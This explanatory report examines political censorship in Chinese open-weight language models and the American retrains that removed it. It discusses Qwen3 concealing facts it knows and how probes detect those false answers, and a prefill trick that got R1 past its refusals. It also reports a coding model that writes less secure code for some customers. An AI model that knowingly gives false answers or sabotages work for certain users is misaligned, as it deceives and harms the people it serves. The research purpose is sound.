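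If post-training made refusal 20 times as likely on the Tiananmen question and twice as likely on the Gwangju question, the result would be log 20 − log 2, or about 2.3. A result near zero would mean post-training had not singled out Tiananmen. Researchers would need to repeat the test in Chinese and English and count answers that give the official narrative separately from refusals.

### What Qwen3 knows and denies

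Researchers studying AI deception usually have to train a model to hide something before they can test ways of finding it. Casademunt and colleagues used Qwen3 because Alibaba had already given it a comparable behaviour. By their account, the models contain accurate information about some sensitive subjects but have learned to conceal it.

The team tested many ways of getting the models to answer honestly. Some changed the prompt or the start of the answer, and others trained the models further on honesty in general. Several made accurate answers more common, and the most effective also worked on larger open-weight models.

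These results are good evidence that Qwen3's weights contained the facts. General honesty training does not teach a model what happened in Beijing in 1989, so the model must have learned it earlier, most likely in pre-training. Gaps in the training data therefore cannot be the main reason for the false answers on these subjects. The results don't show which post-training stage made false answers common, or that Alibaba set out to train the model to lie. Training that rewarded official answers could have the same effect whether or not the people who chose those answers believed them.

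Casademunt and colleagues also tried to detect false answers. A language model used to classify answers came close to the best result they thought possible. Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, did about as well with less computation. If a probe can distinguish Qwen3's false answers from its true ones, the model may represent the difference internally even when its answer is false.

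Frank (2026) gives reason for caution about such probes. In nine open-weight models from five developers, probes identified politically sensitive questions with perfect accuracy, but they separated questions about food from questions about technology just as easily. When Frank asked four of the models about Tiananmen in Chinese, one gave propaganda, one gave facts, one invented an answer and one deflected. All four recognised the question as sensitive, so recognition alone cannot explain why only some of them avoided the facts.

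A model's internal activity at one point in a text is a list of several thousand numbers. With 200 questions and 4,000 numbers for each, a linear rule can almost always separate those questions into any two groups, even random ones. Success on new questions is more informative, but the rule may work only because the groups cover different subjects.

Frank's objection applies most strongly to probes that detect a topic. A probe for falsehood is more convincing if researchers train it on statements unrelated to China and it then separates true from false answers about the same Chinese event. Those answers have similar subjects and vocabulary, so differences other than truth are less likely to explain the result.

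### The studies of October 2026

CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, published on 2 October 2026, reports that Airbnb and Uber use Qwen and that people have downloaded it more than 3 billion times. It cites new research in which Qwen failed to acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and describes the model as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". The work on Qwen3 suggests this description is misleading, because a model can deny an event and still have the facts in its weights.

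Hirundo, a company that tests and modifies AI models, published similar findings the same month. *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) describes a Hirundo test in which a Qwen model denied that there were forced labour camps for Uyghurs and avoided questions about Tiananmen. Nearly nine in ten of its answers on sensitive subjects showed censorship, political bias or propaganda. The similarity does not establish that Hirundo did the research behind the CBS report.

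The rate was much lower for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model. Hirundo found censorship, bias or propaganda in 46.6 per cent of its answers to 500 questions that Hirundo wrote. The difference can show that training for code weakened the control only if the other Qwen model received the same questions. Both figures also count refusals together with official narratives and slanted wording.

In Luria (2026), *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, Hirundo then tested whether politics affected Qwen3-Coder's programming. The company had the model write the same web service repeatedly, changing only the sentence that named the customer. Standard attacks succeeded against 70 per cent of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared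 with about a third of those for a neutral customer.

This gap could be a side effect of a political content control, but it is not one itself, because the model neither avoids a political question nor states an official position. Hirundo tested only one model on one task, chosen because it had shown the clearest gap among 11. Fresh runs can confirm the gap on that task, but they cannot show that it extends to others. Testing an American model would show whether the gap is particular to Qwen, and testing Qwen's base model would show whether it appeared in post-training. Hirundo says its study cannot show whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

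*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports on hundreds of open questions that the testing company Vals AI put to Chinese and other models in five languages. The evaluation separates refusals from endorsements of official positions. It scores models from −1 to +1, with positive values for agreeing with official positions, praising the Chinese government or favouring state authority. Qwen3.8 Max, Alibaba's largest model, is second in the published chart, apparently behind only the original R1. Recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's latest rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead.

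By default, a refusal or an empty answer scores zero, the same as a mixed answer. If Alibaba's filter blocked some of Qwen3.8 Max's most favourable answers, the score would understate the lean in the weights, and if it blocked critical answers, the score would overstate it.

The most specific figure for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B comes from Interpretic AI, a company that released a modified version with the controls removed. Interpretic asked the original model 145 political questions in Chinese, and a language model judged the answers. It marked 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions (86.7 per cent) as censored. After Interpretic changed the model's weights, the count on the same questions fell to 4, so most of the control must have been in the weights and not in a filter.

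With 113 questions, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 79 to 92 per cent. The judge is a larger source of doubt, since *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* notes that Interpretic does not name it or say whether people checked any of its verdicts. Interpretic also benefits from a high figure for the original model and a low one for its own version. By 1 November, the review had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team to either Interpretic or Hirundo.

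The large contrast with QwQ-32B's 13 refusals in 10,030 prompts does not measure how far Alibaba tightened its models in the 19 months between the two, because the tests differed. Interpretic used Chinese questions that were not selected using R1, and its judge looked for censorship in general, not only clear refusals. Both models' weights are public, so researchers could compare them fairly by putting Interpretic's questions to QwQ-32B and using the same judge.

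## Kimi, GLM and differences by developer and language

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking repeats official Chinese positions far more often in Chinese than in English. CAISI, the US government centre that had evaluated DeepSeek's models, tested it in November 2025, the month of its release. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party talking points in the test, roughly the same share as DeepSeek's R1-0528. It agreed with 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

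### Kimi's weights and Moonshot's service

NIST does not say whether CAISI ran Kimi's downloaded weights or used a hosted service. It refers readers to the DeepSeek evaluation for the method, and in that evaluation CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself.

Even if CAISI used Moonshot's service, a deployment filter would not explain the result well. A blocked answer contains no talking points, so a filter would lower the score. Moonshot's chat site also blocked similar numbers of English and Chinese queries in March 2025, so its filter would not make the score nearly four times as high in Chinese. The model itself probably wrote the official positions, although a hidden system prompt could have encouraged them.

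There is less evidence about the weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 27 July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but not its political answers. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's service with the official weights hosted by Together. Moonshot's service refused 70 per cent of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 4 per cent for the weights on Together.

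Moonshot's service returned empty responses to most of the harmless prompts it failed to answer, which Agarwal attributes to a filter. The filter may not explain every empty response, because reasoning was on at Moonshot and off at Together, and a reasoning model can return an empty answer if it reaches its token limit. None of the prompts was political, but anyone who measures K3's political refusals through Moonshot's service could make the same mistake of counting responses blocked by the filter as refusals by the model.

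### What Moonshot discloses about training

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the training of an earlier model in the series. Moonshot used its previous model, K1.5, and several in-house specialist models to write candidate answers for SFT, which people or language models then judged and filtered. If the prompts included questions about Taiwan and K1.5 answered them with official narratives, K2 could have learned those narratives without anyone at Moonshot writing a new political example.

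Moonshot's safety training began with human-written prompts about risks "such as violence, fraud, and discrimination". An attack model rewrote the prompts as role-play, stories or academic questions, the model being tested answered, and a judge model decided whether the attack had succeeded. The description of this step does not mention politics, but the three risks are only examples.

For open-ended questions, K2 judged its own answers during RL. It compared them in pairs against written rubrics, and the resulting ranking determined the reward. Moonshot had first trained K2 as a judge on a mix of public and in-house preference data. The goals included helpfulness, factuality and safety.

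This method could strengthen a political control that K2 had learned in SFT. If SFT had trained K2 to treat the official account of Xinjiang as correct, then when K2 judges its own answers on the subject, it might rank the ones that follow that account as more factual. RL would then make such answers more likely. Moonshot kept updating the judge with tasks that have checkable answers, but results in mathematics and code would do little to correct how it ranks answers about Xinjiang.

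Moonshot does not disclose how many of the open-ended prompts were political or who ranked the in-house preference data. It refers readers to an appendix for K2's core rubrics, but it describes only in general terms the rubrics its data team wrote for particular contexts, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of those concerned Chinese politics.

K3's post-training had a different structure. According to *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's notes on Moonshot's technical report, the company began with SFT and then used RL to train nine expert models for different domains and levels of effort. It distilled these experts into one model by having that model write its own answers and training it towards the experts' probabilities. If the prompts covered politics, a control in a single expert could reach the final model this way, and no one could tell from K3's answers which expert it came from.

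### The PNAS Nexus study

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Most of the models dated from 2023, but Pan and Xu added DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025.

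In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, gives the Chinese range as 30 to 60 per cent, which leaves out ChatGLM.

Pan and Xu asked most models every question 100 times, so chance has little effect on these rates. However, each conversation contained all 145 questions in random order. A model that has just refused several questions may be more likely to refuse the next one, so the rates might be lower if each question had its own conversation.

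The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. BaiChuan's answers averaged 172 characters. DeepSeek had the highest rate of completely inaccurate answers, at about 22 per cent, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

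A gap in the training data could produce an answer like that, but usually not a refusal. The inaccuracy rates are also less certain than the refusal rates, because the automatic classification agreed with human judgements of accuracy 83 per cent of the time and with human judgements of refusal over 90 per cent.

Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English to test whether Chinese training text could explain the refusals. If the text were the main cause, Chinese models should refuse much less in English and behave more like American models. All the models they compared refused more in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

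This makes ordinary Chinese web text an unlikely main cause. It is weaker evidence against the developer having filtered the training data in both languages, because that would affect English answers too. But removing text seldom makes a model refuse, so post-training or a filter on the service remains the better explanation.

Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, and the two groups of models differed much less on these. A general lack of skill or money at Chinese companies would have affected the answers to those questions too.

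The study is observational and covers one period for each model. Pan and Xu caution that it does not establish that regulation caused the refusals, and they accept that training data and engineering choices may have contributed. They reached the models through APIs, so they can't tell whether a refusal came from the weights or from filters on the service.

The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. Its low refusal rate is consistent with the rules having made later models stricter, but Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it. The data cannot separate the two explanations because they include only one Chinese model from before the rules.

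### Vals AI, Aleph Alpha and the Taiwan benchmark

A later GLM model also suggests that ChatGLM's early date doesn't fully explain its openness. When Vals AI asked GLM-5.3 Flash in English whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and said that the United Nations, journalists and other governments had documented the violations extensively. Ozerov cites this answer, given more than three years after the rules came in, as an example of how Chinese models sometimes criticise their government.

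One answer is weak evidence of how often the model does this. Vals AI's published chart apparently ranks models from most to least pro-China, with Kimi K3 fourth and the larger GLM-5.3 sixth. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro is much lower, below a South Korean model and three American ones, including Gemini 4 Argon. Some models close together in the chart may differ only slightly, but the Chinese models do not all rank above the foreign ones.

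Ozerov also found that forcing models to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially. Chinese models usually refused less and endorsed official positions less often when they ran inside software for coding agents. Comparisons between developers are therefore fair only if all models receive the questions in the same format.

The German company Aleph Alpha published a test of six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 28 September 2026. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the test used 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China. The models gave balanced answers to between 17 and 41 per cent of them. With so many questions, a gap of 24 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

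The remaining answers included refusals, evasions and official narratives. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions, so it could have given balanced answers to at most a third. Another model could have the same share of balanced answers without refusing any questions, by reciting official positions. The share therefore measures how often a model fails to give a balanced answer, but not which political control causes the failure.

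Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers in 70 per cent of cases and Mistral Small in 92 per cent, so an answer that Aleph Alpha counts as unbalanced is not necessarily Chinese propaganda. Jarvis AI notes that Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign AI" to governments and companies and has a commercial interest in making its Chinese competitors look different.

Aleph Alpha also asked about other countries. When asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description but ended by defending China's management of the internet as a source of social stability. This ending looks like a style of political argument that the model learned from many examples, in pre-training or later, since a list of forbidden Chinese subjects would not explain it. Jarvis AI compares the answer with the results of an earlier CEIAS study, in which Chinese models used official rhetoric, such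 as emphasizing non-interference in internal affairs, when asked about human rights, opposition or surveillance.

On Ko's February 2026 benchmark, which covers only Taiwan, MiniMax M2 passed five of the ten questions in Chinese and six in English, while the French model Mistral Large 3 passed four and three. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max passed none in either language. Even this contrast is not conclusive with so few questions. An exact test on the paired answers of MiniMax M2 and R1 gives a p-value of 0.06 in Chinese and 0.03 in English, before correcting for the many pairs of models that could be compared.

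Kimi K2.5 passed two questions in Chinese and one in English. This is weak evidence against CAISI's finding that Kimi K2 Thinking was much more open in English, because the difference is only one question and the two tests used different models and measures. Ko also wrote the Chinese questions in Traditional characters, the standard script in Taiwan. Ozerov found that models gave slightly less pro-China answers to Traditional than to Simplified Chinese, so Ko's choice may have reduced the gap between Chinese and English.

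### Different controls under the same law

All the Chinese developers in these tests work under the same national rules, yet their models differ widely.

| Test | Measure | Most controlled Chinese model | Least controlled Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | Questions refused in Chinese | BaiChuan (60%) | ChatGLM (10%) |
| Ko | Taiwan questions passed in Chinese | DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max (0 of 10) | DeepSeek Chat and MiniMax M2 (5 of 10) |
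| Jarvis AI, on Aleph Alpha's test | Balanced answers | 17% | 41% |
| Ozerov | Apparent rank by pro-China lean | DeepSeek R1 | MiMo V2.6 Pro |

Hosting affects some of these comparisons. Ko received server errors from Qwen3 Max on several questions, including "Is Taiwan a country?", and counted them as failures. Comparing downloaded weights avoids this problem. When Naseh and colleagues ran QwQ-32B locally, it gave clear refusals to almost none of the prompts that R1 had censored, and most of those few refusals concerned the Tiananmen killings. Even allowing for how the prompts were chosen, the two companies evidently released weights with very different levels of control.

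The rules allow these differences between developers. Pan and Xu describe the Interim Measures as requiring government approval of every Chinese model before release, but the measures apply to public services in mainland China, not to the publication of weights. TC260's tests set minimum pass rates, which developers can exceed by different margins. The tests also allow the model to receive instructions, so a company could pass with a system prompt and publish the weights without it.

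ChinaTalk writes that developers must fine-tune their models to match "core socialist values" before registering them. TC260 requires fine-tuning to fix faults, but its pass rates apply to the model's answers. A developer whose model already gives acceptable answers has less to correct, and its training examples and rewards can be quite different from a competitor's.

Enforcement also affected different stages of development and deployment at different companies. From April to July 2025, China's internet regulator ran a campaign against misuse of AI. According to the regulator, as quoted by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set standards for crawling the web, while 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved their software for recognising and blocking sensitive content. BaiChuan's changes could alter the pre-training text of its next model, whereas better blocking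 software would leave the weights unchanged.

### Corpora and teachers as other explanations

Differences between corpora could produce some of the variation even if post-training were the same. If one company used much more state media than another, or more of a curated collection such as the one Cowhig describes, its models would probably repeat official wording more often. Developers rarely disclose their sources, so nobody can compare the corpora directly.

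DeepSeek's V3, R1 and R1-0528 share a base model, and therefore a pretraining corpus, yet in SpeechMap's test the share of complete answers in Chinese fell from about half to almost none across the three. Post-training can therefore create differences as large as those between companies. The corpus may still contribute at other companies, particularly where models differ in repeating official narratives but not in refusals.

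Teacher models are a second possible source of variation. Moonshot used K1.5 to write answers for K2, and Alibaba used older Qwen models to prepare data for Qwen3. A model trained on general examples from a heavily controlled teacher could inherit its controls, while one trained on examples from an American model would start with fewer.

Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia, may be an example of such inheritance. Aleph Alpha found the Party line in 17 per cent of the model's answers. According to Jarvis AI, Aleph Alpha links this to training records generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models, about 3,500 out of 9.3 million.

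Those records make up only 0.04 per cent of the data, compared with about 3 per cent in the experiment by Naseh and colleagues that taught a model to censor answers about Taiwan. A small number of examples might be enough if they are the only ones on the subject. The official answers could also have come from Nvidia's pre-training text or from other parts of the post-training data. Retraining the model without the 3,500 records would test Aleph Alpha's explanation.

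CTGT's student model, trained only on DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to finance problems, did not pick up such a control. Semafor reports that V4 Flash answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student's answer referred to "internment-type facilities". The 3,500 records could still have affected Nemotron if some of them were about politics.

Choosing a teacher model is part of post-training, so a control inherited from the teacher would still result from post-training choices. But inheritance would weaken the inference that a company decided how strict its model should be. A developer could release a model with strong controls because it reused an older model's answers, even if its staff never discussed Taiwan or Xinjiang.

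### Strong control in Chinese, weak control in English

Kimi K2 Thinking's scores of 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English would make sense if most of its political training examples were in Chinese. Moonshot would have good reason to write them in Chinese, since the rules cover services for the public in mainland China. SFT would teach the model to give official answers to questions in Chinese, and this behaviour would carry over only partly to English. The minimal scores in Spanish and Arabic also fit this explanation, since there would be few or no political examples in those languages.

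Pre-training could produce the same pattern. State media are common in Chinese web text, while English, Spanish and Arabic pages about China come largely from outside the country. Fortune (2026) reports that American models also give answers more favourable to China's leaders when asked in Chinese.

The size of the gap helps somewhat in choosing between the explanations. Ozerov found much larger differences between languages in Chinese models than in American ones. In CAISI's September test, the American models agreed with only 2 to 3 per cent of the talking points. If American and Chinese companies crawl similar Chinese web pages, those pages alone would not explain a score of 26 per cent, though the scores come from different versions of the test. The Chinese company would have to train on a larger share of official text or add political post-training.

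R1-0528 is stronger evidence for post-training, because it is far stricter than R1 in Chinese but not in English, and the two models share a base model. Post-training could also explain Kimi's controls, but Moonshot's pre-training data differ from DeepSeek's, and their contribution cannot be inferred from R1-0528.

A model may also treat the language as a clue to where the user lives. Ozerov tested this by adding a system prompt that placed the model inside a company in a particular country. Chinese models generally gave less pro-China answers when the prompt named the United States. The weights and the language of the question stayed the same, so the models could evidently give more than one kind of answer in one language. Post-training could teach a model to adapt this way, but so could pre-training on documents written for different national audiences.

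Kimi's results may differ from Pan and Xu's partly because the two studies measured different things. Pan and Xu counted refusals and found a fairly small gap between languages, while CAISI counted answers that gave official positions and found a large gap for Kimi. Refusal may carry over from Chinese to English more easily than the wording of Chinese state media does. But the tests also used different models and questions, and no one has measured both behaviours in Kimi with the same set of prompts.

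A base model would allow a direct test. Researchers could ask the base and finished versions of the same model to complete the same transcripts in both languages, and calculate the share *S* of talking points in their answers:

[S_finished(Chinese) − S_base(Chinese)] − [S_finished(English) − S_base(English)]

Suppose a finished model scored 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, as Kimi K2 Thinking did. If its base model scored 20 and 5 per cent, post-training would have added 4 points to the 19-point gap between languages, and most of the gap would date from pre-training. If the base model scored 6 and 4 per cent, post-training would have added 17 points, nearly the whole gap. Moonshot has published a base model for Kimi K2, so outside researchers could run this test on that generation of Kimi.

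## R1-1776 and MAI-DS-R1: controls removed by retraining

Two American companies retrained R1 to remove its political controls before Huawei retrained it to tighten them. Perplexity released R1-1776 in February 2025, naming it after the year of the US Declaration of Independence, and Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 in April. A decensoring retrain is further training of a released model to remove its political content controls. Both companies published the new weights, so anyone with enough hardware can compare them with R1's.

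### How Perplexity retrained R1

According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts first listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a multilingual classifier for these topics, used it to find 40,000 sensitive prompts, and discarded any that contained personal information. It paired each prompt with a factual answer and a reasoning trace in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs.

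The reasoning traces in Perplexity's examples may have mattered as much as the answers, because they would have trained R1 to reason about political questions. R1 tended to skip its reasoning on these questions, but it answered nearly all of Naseh and colleagues' prompts when they made it reason.

The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes the prompts as users' prompts that had already triggered censored responses, whereas *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* mentions only selection by topic. If Perplexity selected them by topic alone, R1 may already have answered some of them properly.

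Perplexity did not publish the training data. It said accurate, well-reasoned answers were among the hardest things to find, but The Decoder notes that Perplexity did not disclose where the answers and reasoning traces came from. If R1 wrote them after some prompting, it had learned the facts before the retraining, but if people or another company's model wrote them, the retraining could have taught R1 facts it lacked.

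### Perplexity's own test

Perplexity tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. According to the model card, *R1 1776*, human annotators and language models judged how likely a model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" answer. Perplexity also released a smaller version, whose model card, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, includes a "China Censorship" score for DeepSeek's own distilled version of R1. The table combines the scores from the 70B card with those in *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, on the assumption that all of them are percentages of censored answers.

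| Model | Developer | Censored answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | About 85% |
| Llama 70B student of R1 | DeepSeek | 80.53% |
| V3 | DeepSeek | About 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | About 5% |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | About 1% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0% |
| 70B version of R1-1776 | Perplexity | 0.2% |
| R1-1776 | Perplexity | 0% |

A score of zero on 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent on similar prompts. The prompts may well have covered the same topics as the training data. If so, the test would also have missed any subject left off the list of 300. It is also unclear how many verdicts came from people and how many from language models.

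The retraining barely affected R1's other abilities in Perplexity's tests. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 80.96 to 79.8 per cent, a difference of about a third of a problem on a 30-problem test, and its scores on three other benchmarks changed by a few tenths of a point.

### R1-1776 compared with R1's reasoned answers

Naseh and colleagues independently tested R1-1776 on the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and it censored none of them. The result does not depend on Perplexity's list of topics. However, the prompts were in English, and an answer that fluently repeated the official narrative might not have counted as censorship. They also used Perplexity's API instead of the downloaded weights, so hidden instructions could have influenced the answers.

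They then compared R1-1776's accuracy with the original R1's. To get R1 to answer, they began its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", one of its most common openings, and repeated the phrase if R1 still did not reason. They drew 600 prompts, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and two OpenAI models judged which answer was more factually accurate. GPT-4.1 chose R1's answer in 58.17 per cent of cases and o3 in 62.5 per cent.

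One prompt was about how the work of Qin Yongmin, a Chinese dissident, had intersected with wider political developments and encouraged debate about intellectual freedom. R1-1776's answer described Qin as a student leader and key organiser of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and as a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. In GPT-4.1's assessment, both claims were false, whereas R1's answer had correctly traced Qin's activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s and described Qin as a signatory of the charter, not an author.

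R1-1776's answer gets Qin's life wrong, but it would pass a test for censorship because it neither refuses nor repeats an official narrative. The retraining may have contributed to the mistake. If many of Perplexity's training answers about dissidents mentioned Tiananmen, the model could have learned to connect other dissidents with the protests too. Checking this would require the training data, and one example cannot show how common such errors are.

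With 600 comparisons, chance accounts for a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, so both judges preferred R1 more often than chance would explain. But the judges had to pick a winner, so if both answers were accurate, they may have decided on detail or style. Both judges were language models from the same company, so they may make the same mistakes, and a model working from memory can be wrong about a little-known dissident. Historians checking individual claims against documents would provide better evidence, particularly if they could declare a tie.

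Naseh and colleagues also tried to measure political bias by comparing both models' answers with those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which they treated as relatively unbiased. GPT-4.1 judged R1's answer closer to o3-mini-high's than R1-1776's was in 69.83 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that R1-1776 may still be biased or further from neutral.

That conclusion depends on the reference model, o3-mini-high, being neutral, and its willingness to answer the prompts does not show that it is. Naseh and colleagues had already removed the prompts it flagged as unsafe, so it was likely to answer most of the rest. The score measures how similar an answer is to o3-mini-high's, as judged by another OpenAI model. If o3-mini-high gives a cautious answer about Xinjiang, a mild answer from R1 will look closer to it than a blunt one from R1-1776, even if the blunt answer is more accurate.

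The accuracy comparison is better evidence of what R1 knew. When prompted to reason, R1 gave answers that both judges usually preferred to those of a model trained specifically on the subject. R1 must therefore have known much of the relevant information before Perplexity retrained it.

### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft used far more data, about 350,000 examples on blocked topics, according to *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025). The team collected keywords, turned each into several questions, translated the questions into various languages, and generated answers with reasoning. It also added 110,000 safety examples from the public training data for Tulu 3, an open model, to teach R1 to refuse harmful requests.

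Microsoft gives two accounts of which models wrote the political answers. Hassan and colleagues credit R1 and Microsoft's internal models, but the *MAI-DS-R1* entry in Microsoft's Azure model catalogue says R1 generated the reasoning and answers for both sets of questions. If the catalogue is right, Microsoft mainly taught R1 to give answers it could already produce. If internal models wrote some of the answers, they may have filled gaps in R1's knowledge.

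Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1 on about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, on topics that R1 blocked. The model answered 99.3 per cent of them and R1-1776 answered 99.1 per cent, a difference of about seven prompts that could easily be chance. Microsoft had used nearly nine times as many political examples as Perplexity, so the similar scores suggest that Perplexity's 40,000 were enough to stop most refusals.

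Hassan and colleagues also report that MAI-DS-R1 answered 2.2 times as many prompts as the original R1, which means R1 answered about 45 per cent. R1 would have scored close to zero if Microsoft had kept only prompts that R1 reliably blocked, so the company probably chose many of the prompts by topic. Perplexity's figures imply that R1 properly answered only about 15 per cent of the questions in Perplexity's test. The two companies evidently used different questions or definitions of a proper answer.

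An internal language model also rated each answer from 0 to 4 for "satisfaction", meaning relevance to the question, not accuracy. MAI-DS-R1 scored 1.3 times as high as R1-1776, whose answers Hassan and colleagues describe as factual but templated and sometimes less relevant. In their example, R1 answered a question about the pros and cons of population control by praising the Chinese government's population policies, although the question had not mentioned China. Both retrained models listed advantages and disadvantages.

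Microsoft reduced R1's political refusals while making the model stricter in other areas. On 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, MAI-DS-R1 produced harmful content less than half as often as R1 or R1-1776, in both its reasoning and its answers. R1 and R1-1776 provided the lyrics of "Piano Man" when asked, but MAI-DS-R1 declined on copyright grounds.

General ability also held up in Microsoft's tests. But Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, reports that R1-1776 did significantly worse on a set of mathematics problems in Chinese. Perplexity's retraining may have had a side effect in Chinese that the company's four published benchmarks did not detect.

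### Official answers in Chinese

Early tests of R1-1776 in Chinese were much less favourable than Perplexity's own. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025), published on 4 March, found that Perplexity's free version handled most contentious questions about China with more nuance in English, but its Chinese answers had hardly changed. In Chinese, it still called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China since ancient times". Asked about human rights abuses in Xinjiang, it praised the Chinese government and blamed foreign forces for false accusations.

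SpeechMap's developer, xlr8harder, found that R1-1776 also refused many of 50 politically sensitive requests in Chinese. According to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, xlr8harder suggested that uneven results across languages in general might reflect a "generalization failure". For R1-1776, that could mean training in English carried over only partly to Chinese. Perplexity's prompts were multilingual, but too few may have been in Chinese.

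Microsoft's later figures make it less likely that R1-1776 refused a large share of prompts in Chinese. If Chinese was one of the 11 languages and had an equal share of the 3,300 prompts, about 300 were in Chinese. R1-1776 left only about 30 prompts unanswered across all languages, so it would have answered at least 90 per cent of the Chinese ones. Some of those answers could still have repeated official narratives, since Microsoft's measure of satisfaction did not test accuracy.

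Both of the early tests also predate a correction to Perplexity's service, which had been running a compressed copy of the model.

### The return of refusals after compression

Rager and colleagues applied their search for refused topics to the 70B version of R1-1776. They tested the model at its original precision of 16 bits per parameter and in a copy quantized to 8 bits. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics, including Taiwan, human rights, the Chinese political system and the COVID-19 pandemic. The 16-bit version refused none of them.

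When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model reasoned about the question and described pro-democracy demonstrations led by students, intellectuals and workers. The 8-bit copy left its reasoning trace empty and gave the same stock apology as R1. The difference appeared in both English and Chinese.

They saw similar behaviour in Perplexity's API. An engineer at the company confirmed that the API was running a quantized model, although Perplexity had evaluated the unquantized one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Quantization could therefore explain why testers in March had seen answers in Chinese that followed the official line. It would explain why the China Media Project got better answers in English only if it had weakened the retraining more in Chinese.

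Quantization can undo retraining because fine-tuning often changes each parameter only slightly. Suppose the compressed copy stores values in steps of 0.01. A parameter that retraining moved from 0.231 to 0.233 rounds to 0.23 either way, so the change disappears. Another that moved from 0.234 to 0.236 rounds to 0.24 instead of 0.23, which makes the change five times as large. Across billions of parameters, some of these errors cancel out, but a behaviour that depends on many small adjustments may be lost.

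The forum post *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* offers a similar guess, that the model's learned tendency not to refuse was too fragile to withstand the numerical error from quantization.

The result suggests that Perplexity masked the control in the 70B model without removing it. Let *m* be the model's preference for answering over refusing:

m = logit(answer) − logit(refusal)

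Suppose *m* was −4 before the retraining and +1 afterwards, so the model now answers, but only by a small margin. If rounding then lowers *m* by 2, it becomes −1 and the refusal returns. Rounding errors could not create DeepSeek's exact apology by chance, so the 16-bit weights must still have contained the wording and some connection between it and questions about Tiananmen.

Perplexity probably made its 70B model by retraining the one DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, as Rager and colleagues describe. The company calls its model a distilled version of R1-1776, which could also mean that it trained a fresh Llama model on R1-1776's answers. But a model trained that way would have had little opportunity to learn DeepSeek's apology, which returned in the 70B model.

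The evidence for the full R1-1776 is weaker because the detailed comparison covers only the 70B model, and Rager and colleagues do not specify which size Perplexity's API was running. To test whether the full model's control was also only masked, researchers could quantize its published weights to 8 and 4 bits and repeat the political questions in both languages, using the same conversation format each time. They could do the same with MAI-DS-R1, whose larger training set might have produced a wider margin.

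### Whether a retrain installs another slant

*DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025), a blog post, acknowledges R1's censorship but argues that Perplexity "merely rebranded" the bias and gave it a Western slant. In *Report*, a post on R1-1776's discussion page, c0rnP1ex accuses the company of anti-China propaganda and points to the reference to American independence in the model's name.

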